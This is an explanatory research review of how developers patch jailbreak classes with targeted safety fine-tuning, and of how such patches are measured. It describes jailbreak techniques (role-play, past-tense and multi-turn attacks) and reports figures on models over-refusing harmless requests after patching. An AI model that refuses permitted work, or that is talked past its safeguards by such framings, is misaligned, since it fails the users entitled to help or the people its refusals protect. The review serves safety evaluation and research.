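# Side effects of patching specific jailbreaks through targeted safety fine-tuning

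## What is a jailbreak patch, and what could it damage?

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging a request that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks that share a trick, such as a role-play framing, a change of tense, a very long prompt, or translation into another language, form a jailbreak class. When a developer learns that a trick works, it can train the model further on examples of that trick until the trick stops working. This extra training, called a patch, targets one jailbreak class and starts from a model that already has general safety training.

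The word "patch" comes from software, where a patch can replace a few faulty lines of code and leave the rest of the program alone. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights shared across all its tasks, so training that changes how the model handles a role-played burglary may also change how it handles role-play in general, or French, or arithmetic. The model may start refusing harmless requests, become less capable, or lose some of the caution it learned earlier.

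### How a chat model learns to refuse

A model fresh from pretraining has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and it will carry on from a harmful request about as readily as from a recipe. Developers teach it to refuse afterwards, in safety fine-tuning: training that shows the model how to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by imitation. The developer supplies example answers, and training raises the probability that the model produces them, word by word. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. (In symbols, it minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta r)$. Here $r$ is the rise in the preferred answer's log-probability since the start of training, minus the rise in the rejected answer's; $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the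 range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer chooses.)

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model of September 2026. The models learn to think at length before they answer, which helps them follow the company's safety policies. In such training, a developer can adjust all the weights or use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

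### Why jailbreaks still work

This kind of refusal depends on the model recognising a request as harmful, and a jailbreak interferes with that recognition. In a mild example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked flat, and the model refuses. The user then asks the model to play a retired locksmith in a novel who is telling an apprentice how to do it, and the model, in character, gives the same help it had refused to give.

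*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports tests of eight open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model received 264 harmful requests, first stated plainly and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the jailbreaks. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, varied a lot with the type of jailbreak. It reached 35.7% for role-play and template attacks. It stayed below 15% for odd encodings, small changes to the wording and blunt commands to ignore the rules, perhaps in part because some models could not decode the request.

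The sharpest rise was in violent crime, where the models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of plain requests and 16.67% of disguised ones. Maple and colleagues interpret this as the models refusing requests that are stated openly but failing to recognize the same requests when the attack disguises them.

The average increase came mostly from the three smaller models, which got worse by about 21 percentage points. The five larger ones, taken together, stayed roughly the same, and three of them gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The automated judge also wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in a sample that people had labelled. Its error rate must have been lower over the whole run, where it flagged fewer than a fifth of all answers, but the exact figures are still unreliable. The gap between role-play and the encoding tricks is large enough to take more seriously, although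 answers in story form are among the harder ones to judge.

Leading closed models do better but are not immune. In OpenAI's tests on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. About one attack in twelve still got past GPT-6 Astra itself.

### How a developer makes a patch

Suppose the locksmith trick has started to circulate. Details differ between developers, but the work goes roughly as follows.

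The developer first collects attacks that succeeded against the model being patched, because prompts the model already refuses need no repair. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a dataset on this principle in *PatchBench*. They ran 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak collections through eight open models and kept only the cases where a model gave an unsafe answer to the harmful request, which were 6,380 of 122,512 answers, or about one in twenty. New attacks can come from users, paid testers or another model. OpenAI, for example, has built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, into the training of its production models.

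A model trained on a single successful prompt could learn to refuse only that exact prompt, so the developer generates variants. The locksmith becomes a ghost or a video game character, the flat becomes a car, and the wording changes each time. Canesse and colleagues derived nineteen harmful variants from every source prompt to test repairs, by paraphrasing it, translating it into French and Spanish, and changing its punctuation, capitals and spelling. The same method can produce training examples, provided the developer holds some variants back for testing.

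Each variant then needs the answer the model should have given. This can be a flat refusal or a safe answer, in which the old locksmith stays in character but reveals nothing useful. OpenAI moved towards safe answers with GPT-5, using a method it calls safe-completions. This method trains the model to keep its output safe, whereas older refusal training taught it to classify the user's intent as good or bad. OpenAI reported that the resulting model was safer and substantially more helpful than one with the older training.

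DPO also requires a rejected answer, and the developer can use the harmful text the model produced in response to the jailbreak. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, filter such pairs before training. They drop a pair if its two answers differ too little in safety or if the preferred answer is itself unsafe. The second filter keeps the model from learning to favour the milder of two harmful replies.

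The developer next mixes in everyday conversations with normal, helpful answers. If every role-play in the training set ended in a refusal, the model could fit the training examples by refusing all role-play, which is a much simpler rule than refusing to help with burglary no matter who is supposed to be speaking. The developer can also add lookalike benign prompts, which are harmless prompts that share the attack's wording or framing. In the running example, one such prompt might ask for a scene in which the retired locksmith tells the apprentice why he gave up the trade.

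Then the developer fine-tunes the model on the mixture. The choice of method can already bring side effects with it. Arif and colleagues found that SFT alone kept the text fluent but added little safety, while DPO alone added safety and made the text worse, so they used SFT followed by DPO. (Their patch was a short string of learned vectors in front of the user's input, with the model's weights left alone, so the finding may not carry over to a patch that retrains the weights.)

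The most important retests use attacks that were not part of the training. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts came from an attacker model that had generated no training data. If the patched model refuses the prompts featuring the ghost and the game character but still answers one featuring a locksmith who speaks in verse, the developer goes back to generating variants. Otherwise the developer releases the new version, and attackers start trying to jailbreak it.

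### Why developers rely on patches

According to Arif and colleagues, major versions of a model come out only once or twice a year, so waiting for the next one can leave a known vulnerability open for a long time.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of how much a developer could rely on patching. It presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, for a hypothetical company to make before releasing an assistant capable of helping with large-scale harm. The company pays skilled testers to get harmful requests past its safeguards, measures how long they need, and converts those times into an estimate of risk, which must stay below a fixed threshold.

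The company updates its models every 24 hours, adding to the training data jailbreaks that its filters catch, that people post online or that testers submit for a reward. It also patches during the evaluation, after every three harmful requests a tester gets through or every 24 hours, whichever comes sooner. The measured difficulty of breaking the system therefore already includes the benefit of patching, so the risk estimate would be too low if the patches worked less well in practice.

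In addition to the daily cycle, the company promises that when risk is heading for the threshold, it will bring the risk down within one month by improving safeguards or, at the extreme, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month limit is arbitrary, but they did check it in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak, one that works for any request, suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because the people they worry about need weeks or months for an attempt. They concede that a month would be too slow for harms that take a few days.

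All the claims in this safety case are about misuse, so the argument would still hold if a patch made the assistant turn away half of its harmless users. It would be weaker if a patch damaged an older safeguard without anyone noticing, because one of the claims is that safeguards stay in place and keep working. With one update a day, the company would have about 365 chances a year to cause either problem.

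Real developers describe routines of the same general shape, at a pace they mostly don't disclose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions a programme of jailbreak testing and remediation, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes finding and patching exploits in its browser agent before outsiders use them. (Prompt injection is a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.)

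### Patching the model or patching a filter

The hypothetical company uses the jailbreaks it finds to retrain two kinds of system: the assistant and a guard classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The difference between them matters for side effects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, also distinguishes mitigations in the model from mitigations in the system around it.

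A developer can patch the model's weights so that it declines the locksmith prompt. If the developer patches the guard classifier instead, the model is unchanged and would still explain how to get into the flat, but the classifier blocks the prompt or the answer. Retraining the classifier cannot make the model worse at arithmetic or writing, but the retrained classifier can still block a novelist's legitimate request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a real classifier patch.

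Not every fix involves training. Britain's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to focused training of OpenAI's classifiers. A user sees only that the jailbreak has stopped working. To find out what a patch did to the model, someone has to test the model without its filters, as OpenAI does in the jailbreak section of the Astra system card.

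### What a patch could damage

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. In the running example, the patched model now refuses to write any scene with a locksmith. Similarly, if a patch against translated attacks contains only refusals in Welsh, the model may start refusing Welsh requests for recipes.

In their benchmark, Maple and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer can make a model resistant by teaching it to recognise the form of a jailbreak, and that the model will then reject that form even when the content is benign. They list this as one possible explanation for why three large models did better under attack than without it. Their data can't show whether this happened, because every request in the test was harmful. To detect over-refusal, a tester needs harmless prompts, especially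 ones in the style or language that the patch targeted.

A patch can also make a model less capable or less useful. The patched model still answers, but it may make more arithmetic mistakes, write stilted dialogue, or begin with a paragraph of warnings. Exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, detect some of this damage, but finding stilted dialogue requires comparing actual answers.

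A repair can leave a model's general ability intact yet make it refuse many more harmless requests, or do the reverse, so a developer who measures only one of these effects can miss serious damage. Canesse and colleagues found both patterns when they tested activation steering, which pushes a model's internal signals towards refusal while it runs, without changing its weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, one steering method raised refusals of the harmful prompts and their variants from 31.2% to 81.5% and lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but refusals of harmless lookalikes rose from 2.9% to 29.2%. On Mistral 7B, another method raised refusals of harmless lookalikes only from 0.8% to 4.0%, but the MMLU score fell by almost 12 points, a fifth of its original value. Fine-tuning is a different intervention, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

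Neither test would reveal whether the patch had weakened earlier safety training, because harmless prompts and exam questions don't include harmful requests. After the locksmith patch, the model might answer a translated request that it had learned to refuse in a previous round, or even an undisguised harmful request. To check for this, the developer has to rerun the old attacks, along with plain harmful requests, and compare the attack success rates before and after the patch. Software engineers call this regression testing, and OpenAI reports doing it for GPT-6 Astra with the jailbreaks from its previous testing periods. The developer also has to check the over-refusal rate, because a model that has begun to refuse nearly everything will pass the regression test. On a 24-hour cycle like the one Clymer and colleagues imagine, the developer would have to rerun a growing list of old attacks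 before each day's release.

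## How are side effects measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

To find out what the locksmith patch changed, a tester sends the same prompts to the model before and after the patch and compares its attack success rate and over-refusal rate. As formulas, these are:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful prompts that get a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful prompts sent}}$$

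$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts that the model refuses}}{\text{all harmless prompts sent}}$$

Lower is better for both the attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmless prompts. A model that refuses everything scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Both rates depend on judgments about which prompts are harmful and what counts as a refusal, and mistakes in those judgments can shift the results by many percentage points.

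### Finding harmless prompts that a model might refuse

Models refuse very few random harmless prompts, so to measure unnecessary refusals, testers write harmless prompts that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such questions, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance to unsafe prompts. Examples include where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in Minecraft. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, made by changing the safe questions as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person.

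XSTest classified every answer by hand, separating full refusals from partial ones, such as a model declining to help anyone kill time at an airport and then listing ways to pass it. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate was therefore 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals are counted.

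*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, generated harmful requests in ten categories and then rewrote each into five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to draw a refusal. Three other models classified the rewrites, and the benchmark consists of the 80,000 that a majority classified as safe. A hard subset of about 1,000 contains only prompts that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse the hard harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

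Both benchmarks are now partly outdated. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which ran six models on ten public test sets, reports that the classic over-refusal sets are close to saturated. They can still reveal a patch that does severe damage, because the model would start refusing their prompts again. A smaller shift in the model's caution may not change any answer, because the prompts are now too easy.

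These benchmarks also lack the kinds of prompts on which a jailbreak patch is most likely to do harm. The XSTest prompts are single English questions, and Cui and colleagues told the model that rewrote prompts for OR-Bench to avoid fictional framings. If the locksmith patch had taught the model to refuse all role-play, the model's OR-Bench score might hardly change.

### Matching harmless prompts to the attack

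Newer work pairs each harmless prompt with a harmful one that has nearly the same wording. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) does this for MSafeTemp, a safety dataset in up to 60 languages released in October 2026. A model replaces the few words that make a request harmful with labelled blanks. It translates the resulting template, then fills the blanks once with harmful terms and once with harmless ones. If the model being tested refuses both versions, the template's wording is a likely cause. Only prompts that are safe to answer in full count towards over-refusal. If a good answer would have to leave something out, refusing isn't clearly wrong, so those prompts are used only for training.

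They also put harmless requests inside known jailbreak framings, which is close to what testing a patch requires. The open model Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of the plain harmless prompts in one part of the dataset and 31.1% of the framed ones. Apertus-8B refused 10.2% of the plain prompts and 5.3% of the framed ones. The framed set was a smaller sample, so the differences are approximate, but a test with only plain prompts would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for people who write role-play.

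Small differences in the wording of prompts also affect over-refusal rates. According to *The Safety Operator* (2026), models almost never refuse a harmless prompt that states a protective purpose, such as a request to explain security measures, but they refused ambiguous prompts that share sensitive keywords with a harmful twin about 18–20% of the time. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) controls for topic by keeping the same event or institution in both prompts and changing only the task, from explaining it to persuading people about it. Because an over-refusal rate depends on the prompts as well as the model, comparing a 5% rate from one study with a 20% rate from another is close to meaningless, but a change in the rate on the same prompts can be informative.

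### When the labels are wrong

Some of the prompts labeled harmless are harmful. Cui and colleagues estimated that 1.8% of the prompts that passed their vote were harmful. They assumed that 10% of the rewrites were harmful, that 16% of those passed the vote, and that 4% of the harmless ones failed it. Out of 1,000 rewrites, 880 would pass, and 16 of those would be harmful.

Neuwinger and colleagues had a model judge OR-Bench prompts, and it rated about 20% harmful, roughly eleven times the 1.8% estimate. Their judge came from the GPT-OSS family, and a smaller GPT-OSS model had the highest over-refusal of the leading models they tested, so the judge may be strict. Even so, 1.8% seems too low, at least for the hard subset. That rate would mean about 1,440 harmful prompts in the full benchmark, more than the total number of prompts in the hard subset, and selecting prompts that several models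 refused will tend to pick out the harmful ones. Cui and colleagues also restored flagged prompts when a small model's answer looked safe, so a harmful request that got a vague or useless answer could have returned to the benchmark.

Harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless inflate the over-refusal rate, because a correct refusal counts as a mistake. They can also make the change caused by a patch look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose that 20% of a test set is harmful. If the model refuses all of those prompts both before and after the patch, a 10-point rise in refusals on the harmless prompts appears as an 8-point rise overall. If the model answered all of them before the patch and refuses them all afterwards, the measured over-refusal rate rises by 20 points even if the model refuses no more harmless prompts than before.

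MSafeTemp has the same problem. Neuwinger and colleagues asked people with professional experience in AI safety or content moderation to check its labels in 11 languages, and collected 300 judgements each for harmful and benign prompts. The raters endorsed 91.0% of the "harmful" labels but only 65.3% of the "benign" ones. They called 19.0% of the "benign" labels incorrect, were unsure about 12.3% and skipped the rest. Many disputes concerned fictional or softened scenarios that some raters still considered harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues accept that their over-refusal figures may be too high as a result. Qwen's over-refusal rate of 3.5% is well below the share of disputed labels, so most of the refusals counted against it could have been correct.

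The opposite error, labeling a harmless prompt as harmful, gives an overcautious model credit for refusing it. Only 3.7% of the harmful labels were disputed on these grounds, so mislabeling distorts attack success rates less.

The uneven ratings are also a concern when comparing languages. Raters accepted 79 of 80 labels in both English and German, but 24 of 40 in Croatian. With only one or two raters per language, we can't tell whether the Croatian prompts were worse or the Croatian rater was stricter. Either way, a higher over-refusal rate in Croatian might have nothing to do with the model.

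### A harmless answer may not be a refusal

A model can also fail to give a harmful answer because it didn't understand the question. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and several African languages and sorted their answers to harmful prompts into three groups instead of two: jailbroken, refused and deflected. In a deflected answer, the model neither helped nor refused, usually because it had gone off topic.

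| Share of answers to harmful prompts | English | African languages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jailbroken | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Attack success rate is almost the same in both columns, but refusals fell by more than 15 points, and confused answers made up most of the difference. Confused answers keep the attack success rate low, but this protection disappears as the model gets better at the language. Akinode and colleagues saw signs of this in Amharic, where the newer Grok 4.3 deflected far fewer culturally specific prompts than Grok 3 and gave slightly more harmful answers. A patch that garbled a model's Yoruba could likewise lower its attack success rate and be mistaken for a safety improvement.

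Responses to harmless prompts should also be sorted into answers, refusals and deflections. In English, GPT-4o answered 42% of these prompts, refused 45% and deflected 13%. In Yoruba, it answered 27%, refused 33% and deflected 40%. Yoruba speakers were therefore less likely to get an answer, even though the over-refusal rate was 12 points lower in Yoruba.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) audits answers classed as "not harmful". The models received harmful requests with a link and could fetch the page before answering. When small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of the non-harmful answers were real refusals. Another 51.5% were either claims of difficulty with the language or unusable. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were real refusals and 79.2% were claims of language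 difficulty or unusable.

Some of the unusable answers were generic advice, which might have been an indirect refusal. If those don't count as failures, the failure shares drop to 34.5% and 62.5%. Larger and closed models refused in 70.4% to 90.9% of cases, depending on the language. So the problem is worst for small models in languages they handle poorly.

Both studies used language models to sort the answers, and those judges have trouble with the same languages. In TukaBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of three native speakers on 79.8% of answers in Swahili but only 57.0% in Amharic. That check covered only harmful prompts, so the figures for harmless ones are less certain. Nawal and colleagues did not have people check their sorting of refusals and failures. The individual percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gaps between languages are large enough that I would not expect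 better judges to remove them.

### How far to trust a guard's before-and-after comparison

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) found that a judge's errors mostly do not cancel when the same judge scores a model before and after training. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A guard classifier then labelled the model's answers to harmful requests. The share it flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, but they detected no change in English. A team that tested only in English would have missed the increase in Korean.

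Native Korean speakers then read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. In a training run where the guard measured a rise of 14.1 points, three readers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. One author, who read different samples, detected no rise. By the outside readers' counts, the real damage was about 40% to 75% of the guard's estimate.

The training had changed how the model wrote, and the guard's error rate changed with it. Among the answers the author judged safe in one sample, the guard flagged 3 of 148 from before the training and 9 of 135 from after it. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the guard flagged also rose, by 5.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the rise on harmful prompts leaves 7.2 points, which is closer to what the readers saw. The subtraction is rough because a model that refuses less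 will answer more of the harmless prompts, giving the guard more text to flag.

With a second model, Granite 4.1, the guard measured a rise of 21.1 points, but only two of four readers detected one. I would use a guard's reading as a sign that something may have changed, but not to measure how much. The guard could also undercount unsafe answers from patched models. Nikkumbh and colleagues suspect that it may respond to explicit refusal phrases, which patches teach models to use. If so, it might rate an answer as safe when the answer opens with an apology and then helps anyway.

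### Why a patch needs a control run

In the Korean result, safety got worse even though the training data contained no attacks or harmful answers. A patch usually includes many ordinary conversations, so some of the change after a patch may come from those conversations or from training itself. Comparing only the original model with the patched one can't separate these effects from those of the patch's safety examples.

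A control run separates the effect of the patch examples from the effect of additional training in general. The developer starts from the same original model and trains it for the same number of steps with the same settings, but replaces the patch examples with ordinary data. The effect of the patch examples is the patched model's score minus the control's. For example, suppose the attack success rate on old jailbreaks is 5% in the original model, 12% in the control and 14% after the patch. A before-and-after comparison shows a rise of 9 percentage points, but the patch examples account for only 2 of them.

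The control has to involve real training, because the size of the weight change is not enough to explain the damage from fine-tuning. When Nikkumbh and colleagues changed the weights at random by as much as the fine-tuning had, they detected no rise in flagged Korean answers. The control also needs testing in every language the model is used in, since refusals of harmful prompts fell by 9.3 points in Swahili, which was not in the training data.

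Comparing one patched model with one control isn't enough either. Three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random starting conditions ended with flagged Korean rates of 15.5%, 18.9% and 19.2%, so a 2-point difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

### From borderline prompts to real traffic

A benchmark of borderline prompts is like a driving test held entirely on ice. It shows which cars slide, but it can't give the accident rate for a normal year. For that, the tester needs to know how common each kind of request is. If a share $w$ of traffic is borderline, the overall refusal rate for harmless requests is

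$$R = w\,r_{\text{borderline}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where each $r$ is the refusal rate for that kind of request. The following numbers are invented. Borderline requests make up 1% of a million harmless requests, and a patch raises refusals sharply there and very slightly everywhere else.

| Kind of request | Number | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Extra refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
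| Borderline | 10,000 | 10% | 40% | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4,950 |

The half-point rise results in more people being refused than the 30-point rise does, although the 30-point rise would dominate any report on the patch. Overall, the refusal rate for harmless requests increases from about 0.2% to 1.0%.

The half-point rise is also hard to detect with a small test set. With 250 ordinary prompts, the number of safe prompts in XSTest, the expected number of refusals would rise from 0.25 to 1.5. Even a test with no refusals would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. With 10,000 prompts, the expected number would rise from 10 to 60, which is much easier to detect.

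An overall refusal rate can hide large changes in a small share of traffic. If Welsh makes up 0.1% of traffic and a patch causes the model to refuse every request in Welsh, the overall rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. Developers also need the rate for each language, and perhaps for groups such as novelists, whose ordinary requests can resemble borderline ones.

### The minimum set of tests

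One repair that Nikkumbh and colleagues tried did well on one test and badly on another. They mixed a few dozen of the original model's own refusals, five copies of each, into the harmless training data. In two runs, the flagged Korean rate was 6.2%, almost back to its original level. But the repaired model refused about 15% of safe English prompts, compared with 9.6% for the original model.

To catch all three kinds of damage, a developer would have to run at least the following tests on the original model, the control and the patched model, with any separate filters switched off.

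| Prompts | What to count | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks of the patched class, absent from training | Harmful answers, refusals, off-target answers | Whether the patch works |
| Lookalike benign prompts in the patched framing and language | Useful answers, refusals, off-target answers | Over-refusal near the attack |
| A large random sample of ordinary requests in each language served | Refusals, and which version's answers people prefer | Over-refusal in everyday use; less useful answers |
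| Exam questions, including arithmetic | Correct answers | Lost capability |
| Attacks from earlier patches and plain harmful requests, in patched and unpatched languages | Harmful answers, refusals, off-target answers | Weakened earlier safety training |

Where the patched model and the control differ, native speakers should read a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They should also check the prompt labels.

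## How much over-refusal does training against one style of attack cause?

In published experiments, training against one style of attack raised the over-refusal rate by between almost zero and more than 75 percentage points. Much of that range appears within single experiments, where researchers kept the attack data the same and changed only the harmless data used alongside it. A later section describes a patch against very long prompts that lowered the rate.

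### Four versions of a past-tense patch

In 2024, many leading models would answer a harmful request if the user put it in the past tense, for example by asking how burglars used to get into locked flats. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested 100 harmful requests on several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced. They tried up to 20 past-tense versions of each request and counted a success if any version got a harmful answer. The attack succeeded for 74% of the requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0% when the same requests were asked directly.

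They then patched the model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They made 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired each version with the same one-line refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They trained four models on this data, adding a different number of ordinary conversations from a public chat dataset for each. The conversation counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

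| Refusals as a share of the training data | Ordinary conversations | Over-refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No patch | – | 3% | 74% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 6% | 24% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 22% | 0% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 32% | 2% |
| 30% | about 900 | 61% | 0% |

All four models trained on the same 394 refusals. The refusal share in the first column rises only because the number of ordinary conversations falls, so the 30% model became overcautious without training on any extra refusals. The amount of training can't explain the overcaution either, because the 2% model trained on about fifteen times as many examples as the 30% model and changed the least.

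Raising the share of refusal examples above 5%, and cutting the ordinary data to match, brought no measurable gain in safety and added 39 percentage points of over-refusal. Between 2% and 5%, the attack stopped working and over-refusal more than tripled. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained no model between those two shares, so a mix in that range might stop nearly all the attacks with, say, 10% over-refusal.

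The 2% patch looks good next to Llama 3 8B, an open model that refused 19% of the same harmless prompts and complied with 27% of the attacks. How good it looks depends on the judge, because GPT-4 put the remaining attack success at 24%, while two other judges put it at 10% and 38%. The over-refusal test had 100 prompts, so the rise from 3% to 6% is three prompts and could be chance, but the later rises are too large for that.

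Those 100 harmless prompts covered the same topics as the attacks but, unlike the attacks, weren't written in the past tense. The test wasn't designed to check whether the patched models would still answer a student asking how something bad happened in the past, who is probably the person most likely to be wrongly refused.

### Training on a model's own failures

The GPT-3.5 experiment had no control run. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) included one and used two models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B (8 billion and 3 billion weights). Its attacks came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of mostly long role-play prompts. The training therefore targeted more than a single trick, but most of the prompts follow a recognisable pattern.

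As in an ordinary patch, they trained the model only on attacks that had worked on it. They sampled 5,000 harmful prompts, had the model answer each one 64 times, and used a majority vote of three guard classifiers to decide whether each answer was harmful. A prompt's hardness is the share of its 64 answers judged harmful. For example, if a prompt asks the model to play a locksmith and 16 of the 64 answers reveal the burglary method, its hardness is 25%.

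On the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never worked. Another five worked every time, which left no safe answer to use as a training example. Gupta and colleagues dropped both groups and paired each of the remaining 2,388 prompts with one of the model's own safe answers. They compared five training sets:

- Hard contains the harder half of the remaining prompts, 1,194 of them on the 8B model.
- Random contains a random half of the same pool.
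- Control contains an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts, with the model's own answers.
- Hard-Mixed alternates the Hard prompts one for one with lookalike benign prompts, such as long role-plays that ask for something harmless, each with a helpful answer.
- Random-Mixed does the same with the Random prompts.

The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak's test prompts and refusals of two kinds of harmless prompt. The ranges cover two test sets of jailbreak-shaped prompts, one from WildJailbreak and one from WildGuardMix.

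| Training set | 8B: attack success | 8B: jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts refused | 8B: plain harmless prompts refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts refused | 3B: plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14–22% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 28–32% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 18–28% | 4.1% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90–94% | 55.1% |
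| Random | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91–92% | 43.5% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66–73% | 19.0% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52–55% | 13.7% |

After training on attacks alone, the 8B model refused about four in five harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It also refused about a third of harmless prompts that didn't, which is more worrying for everyday use.

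Most of the increase in refusals came from the attack data. In the control run, training the 8B model on ordinary prompts raised refusals of jailbreak-shaped prompts by 8 to 10 points. Training on the Hard set raised them by 60 to 61 points, so the attack examples account for about 52 points of that increase. On plain harmless prompts, the control run barely changed refusals, so nearly the whole increase there came from the attack data.

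The patch also accounts for only part of the drop in attack success. In the control, ordinary training alone lowered attack success on the 3B model from 20.1% to 11.8%.

### What lookalike prompts won back, and at what price

Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data reversed much of the over-refusal. With the Random set on the 8B model, refusals fell by 35 to 49 points on jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts and by 19 points on plain ones, but WildJailbreak attack success rose from 3.1% to 7.9%. With the Hard set, attack success rose less, by 3 points, but refusals of the jailbreak-shaped prompts also fell less, by 29 to 35 points. The 3B model showed the same pattern but started out worse, and even its best version still refused more than half of the jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts.

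Gupta and colleagues report that mixing raises attack success by 2 to 6 points, which is correct for WildJailbreak. But their figures for the 8B model don't support their claim that the mixed models stay well below the original on all their safety tests. On WildGuardMix attacks, the original model gave harmful answers to 3.2%. The Random patch cut this to 0.9%, but Random-Mixed brought it back up to 4.4%. Hard-Mixed ended at 2.9%, only slightly below the original model.

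The recovery may also not extend to prompts from other sources. The lookalikes used for training came from WildJailbreak, and on that dataset's harmless prompts the 8B Random-Mixed model refused 30.0%, about the same as a control run of equal length (30.5%). On the WildGuardMix prompts, the mixed model refused 39.8%, compared with 24.2% for the control. A developer who tests a patch on lookalikes from the same source as the training data will probably underestimate over-refusal.

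One-for-one mixing added lookalikes and also cut the share of attack examples from 100% to 50%. The past-tense experiment suggests that cutting the share would have helped on its own. Gupta and colleagues argue that lookalikes work better than plain harmless prompts because they show the model the distinction it is getting wrong. This is plausible, but they didn't test a mix of attacks and plain harmless prompts for comparison.

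### Patches against multi-turn attacks

Some evidence on that comparison comes from multi-turn jailbreaks, a different class in which the user starts with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful request over several messages. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built patches from 1,680 such conversations and tested them on four open models. For SFT and DPO, they used two ordinary conversations for every attack conversation.

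They also tried circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations while it produces harmful text, and their own method, X-Boundary. X-Boundary adds two things to circuit breaking: benign prompts that look harmful, and a training term that pushes the model's activations for refusals away from its activations for those prompts. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, OR-Bench and two similar sets, and the table shows the average of the four.

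| Average over-refusal | No patch | SFT | DPO | Circuit breaking | X-Boundary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 37% | 27% | 35% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 46% | 30% | 46% | 20% |
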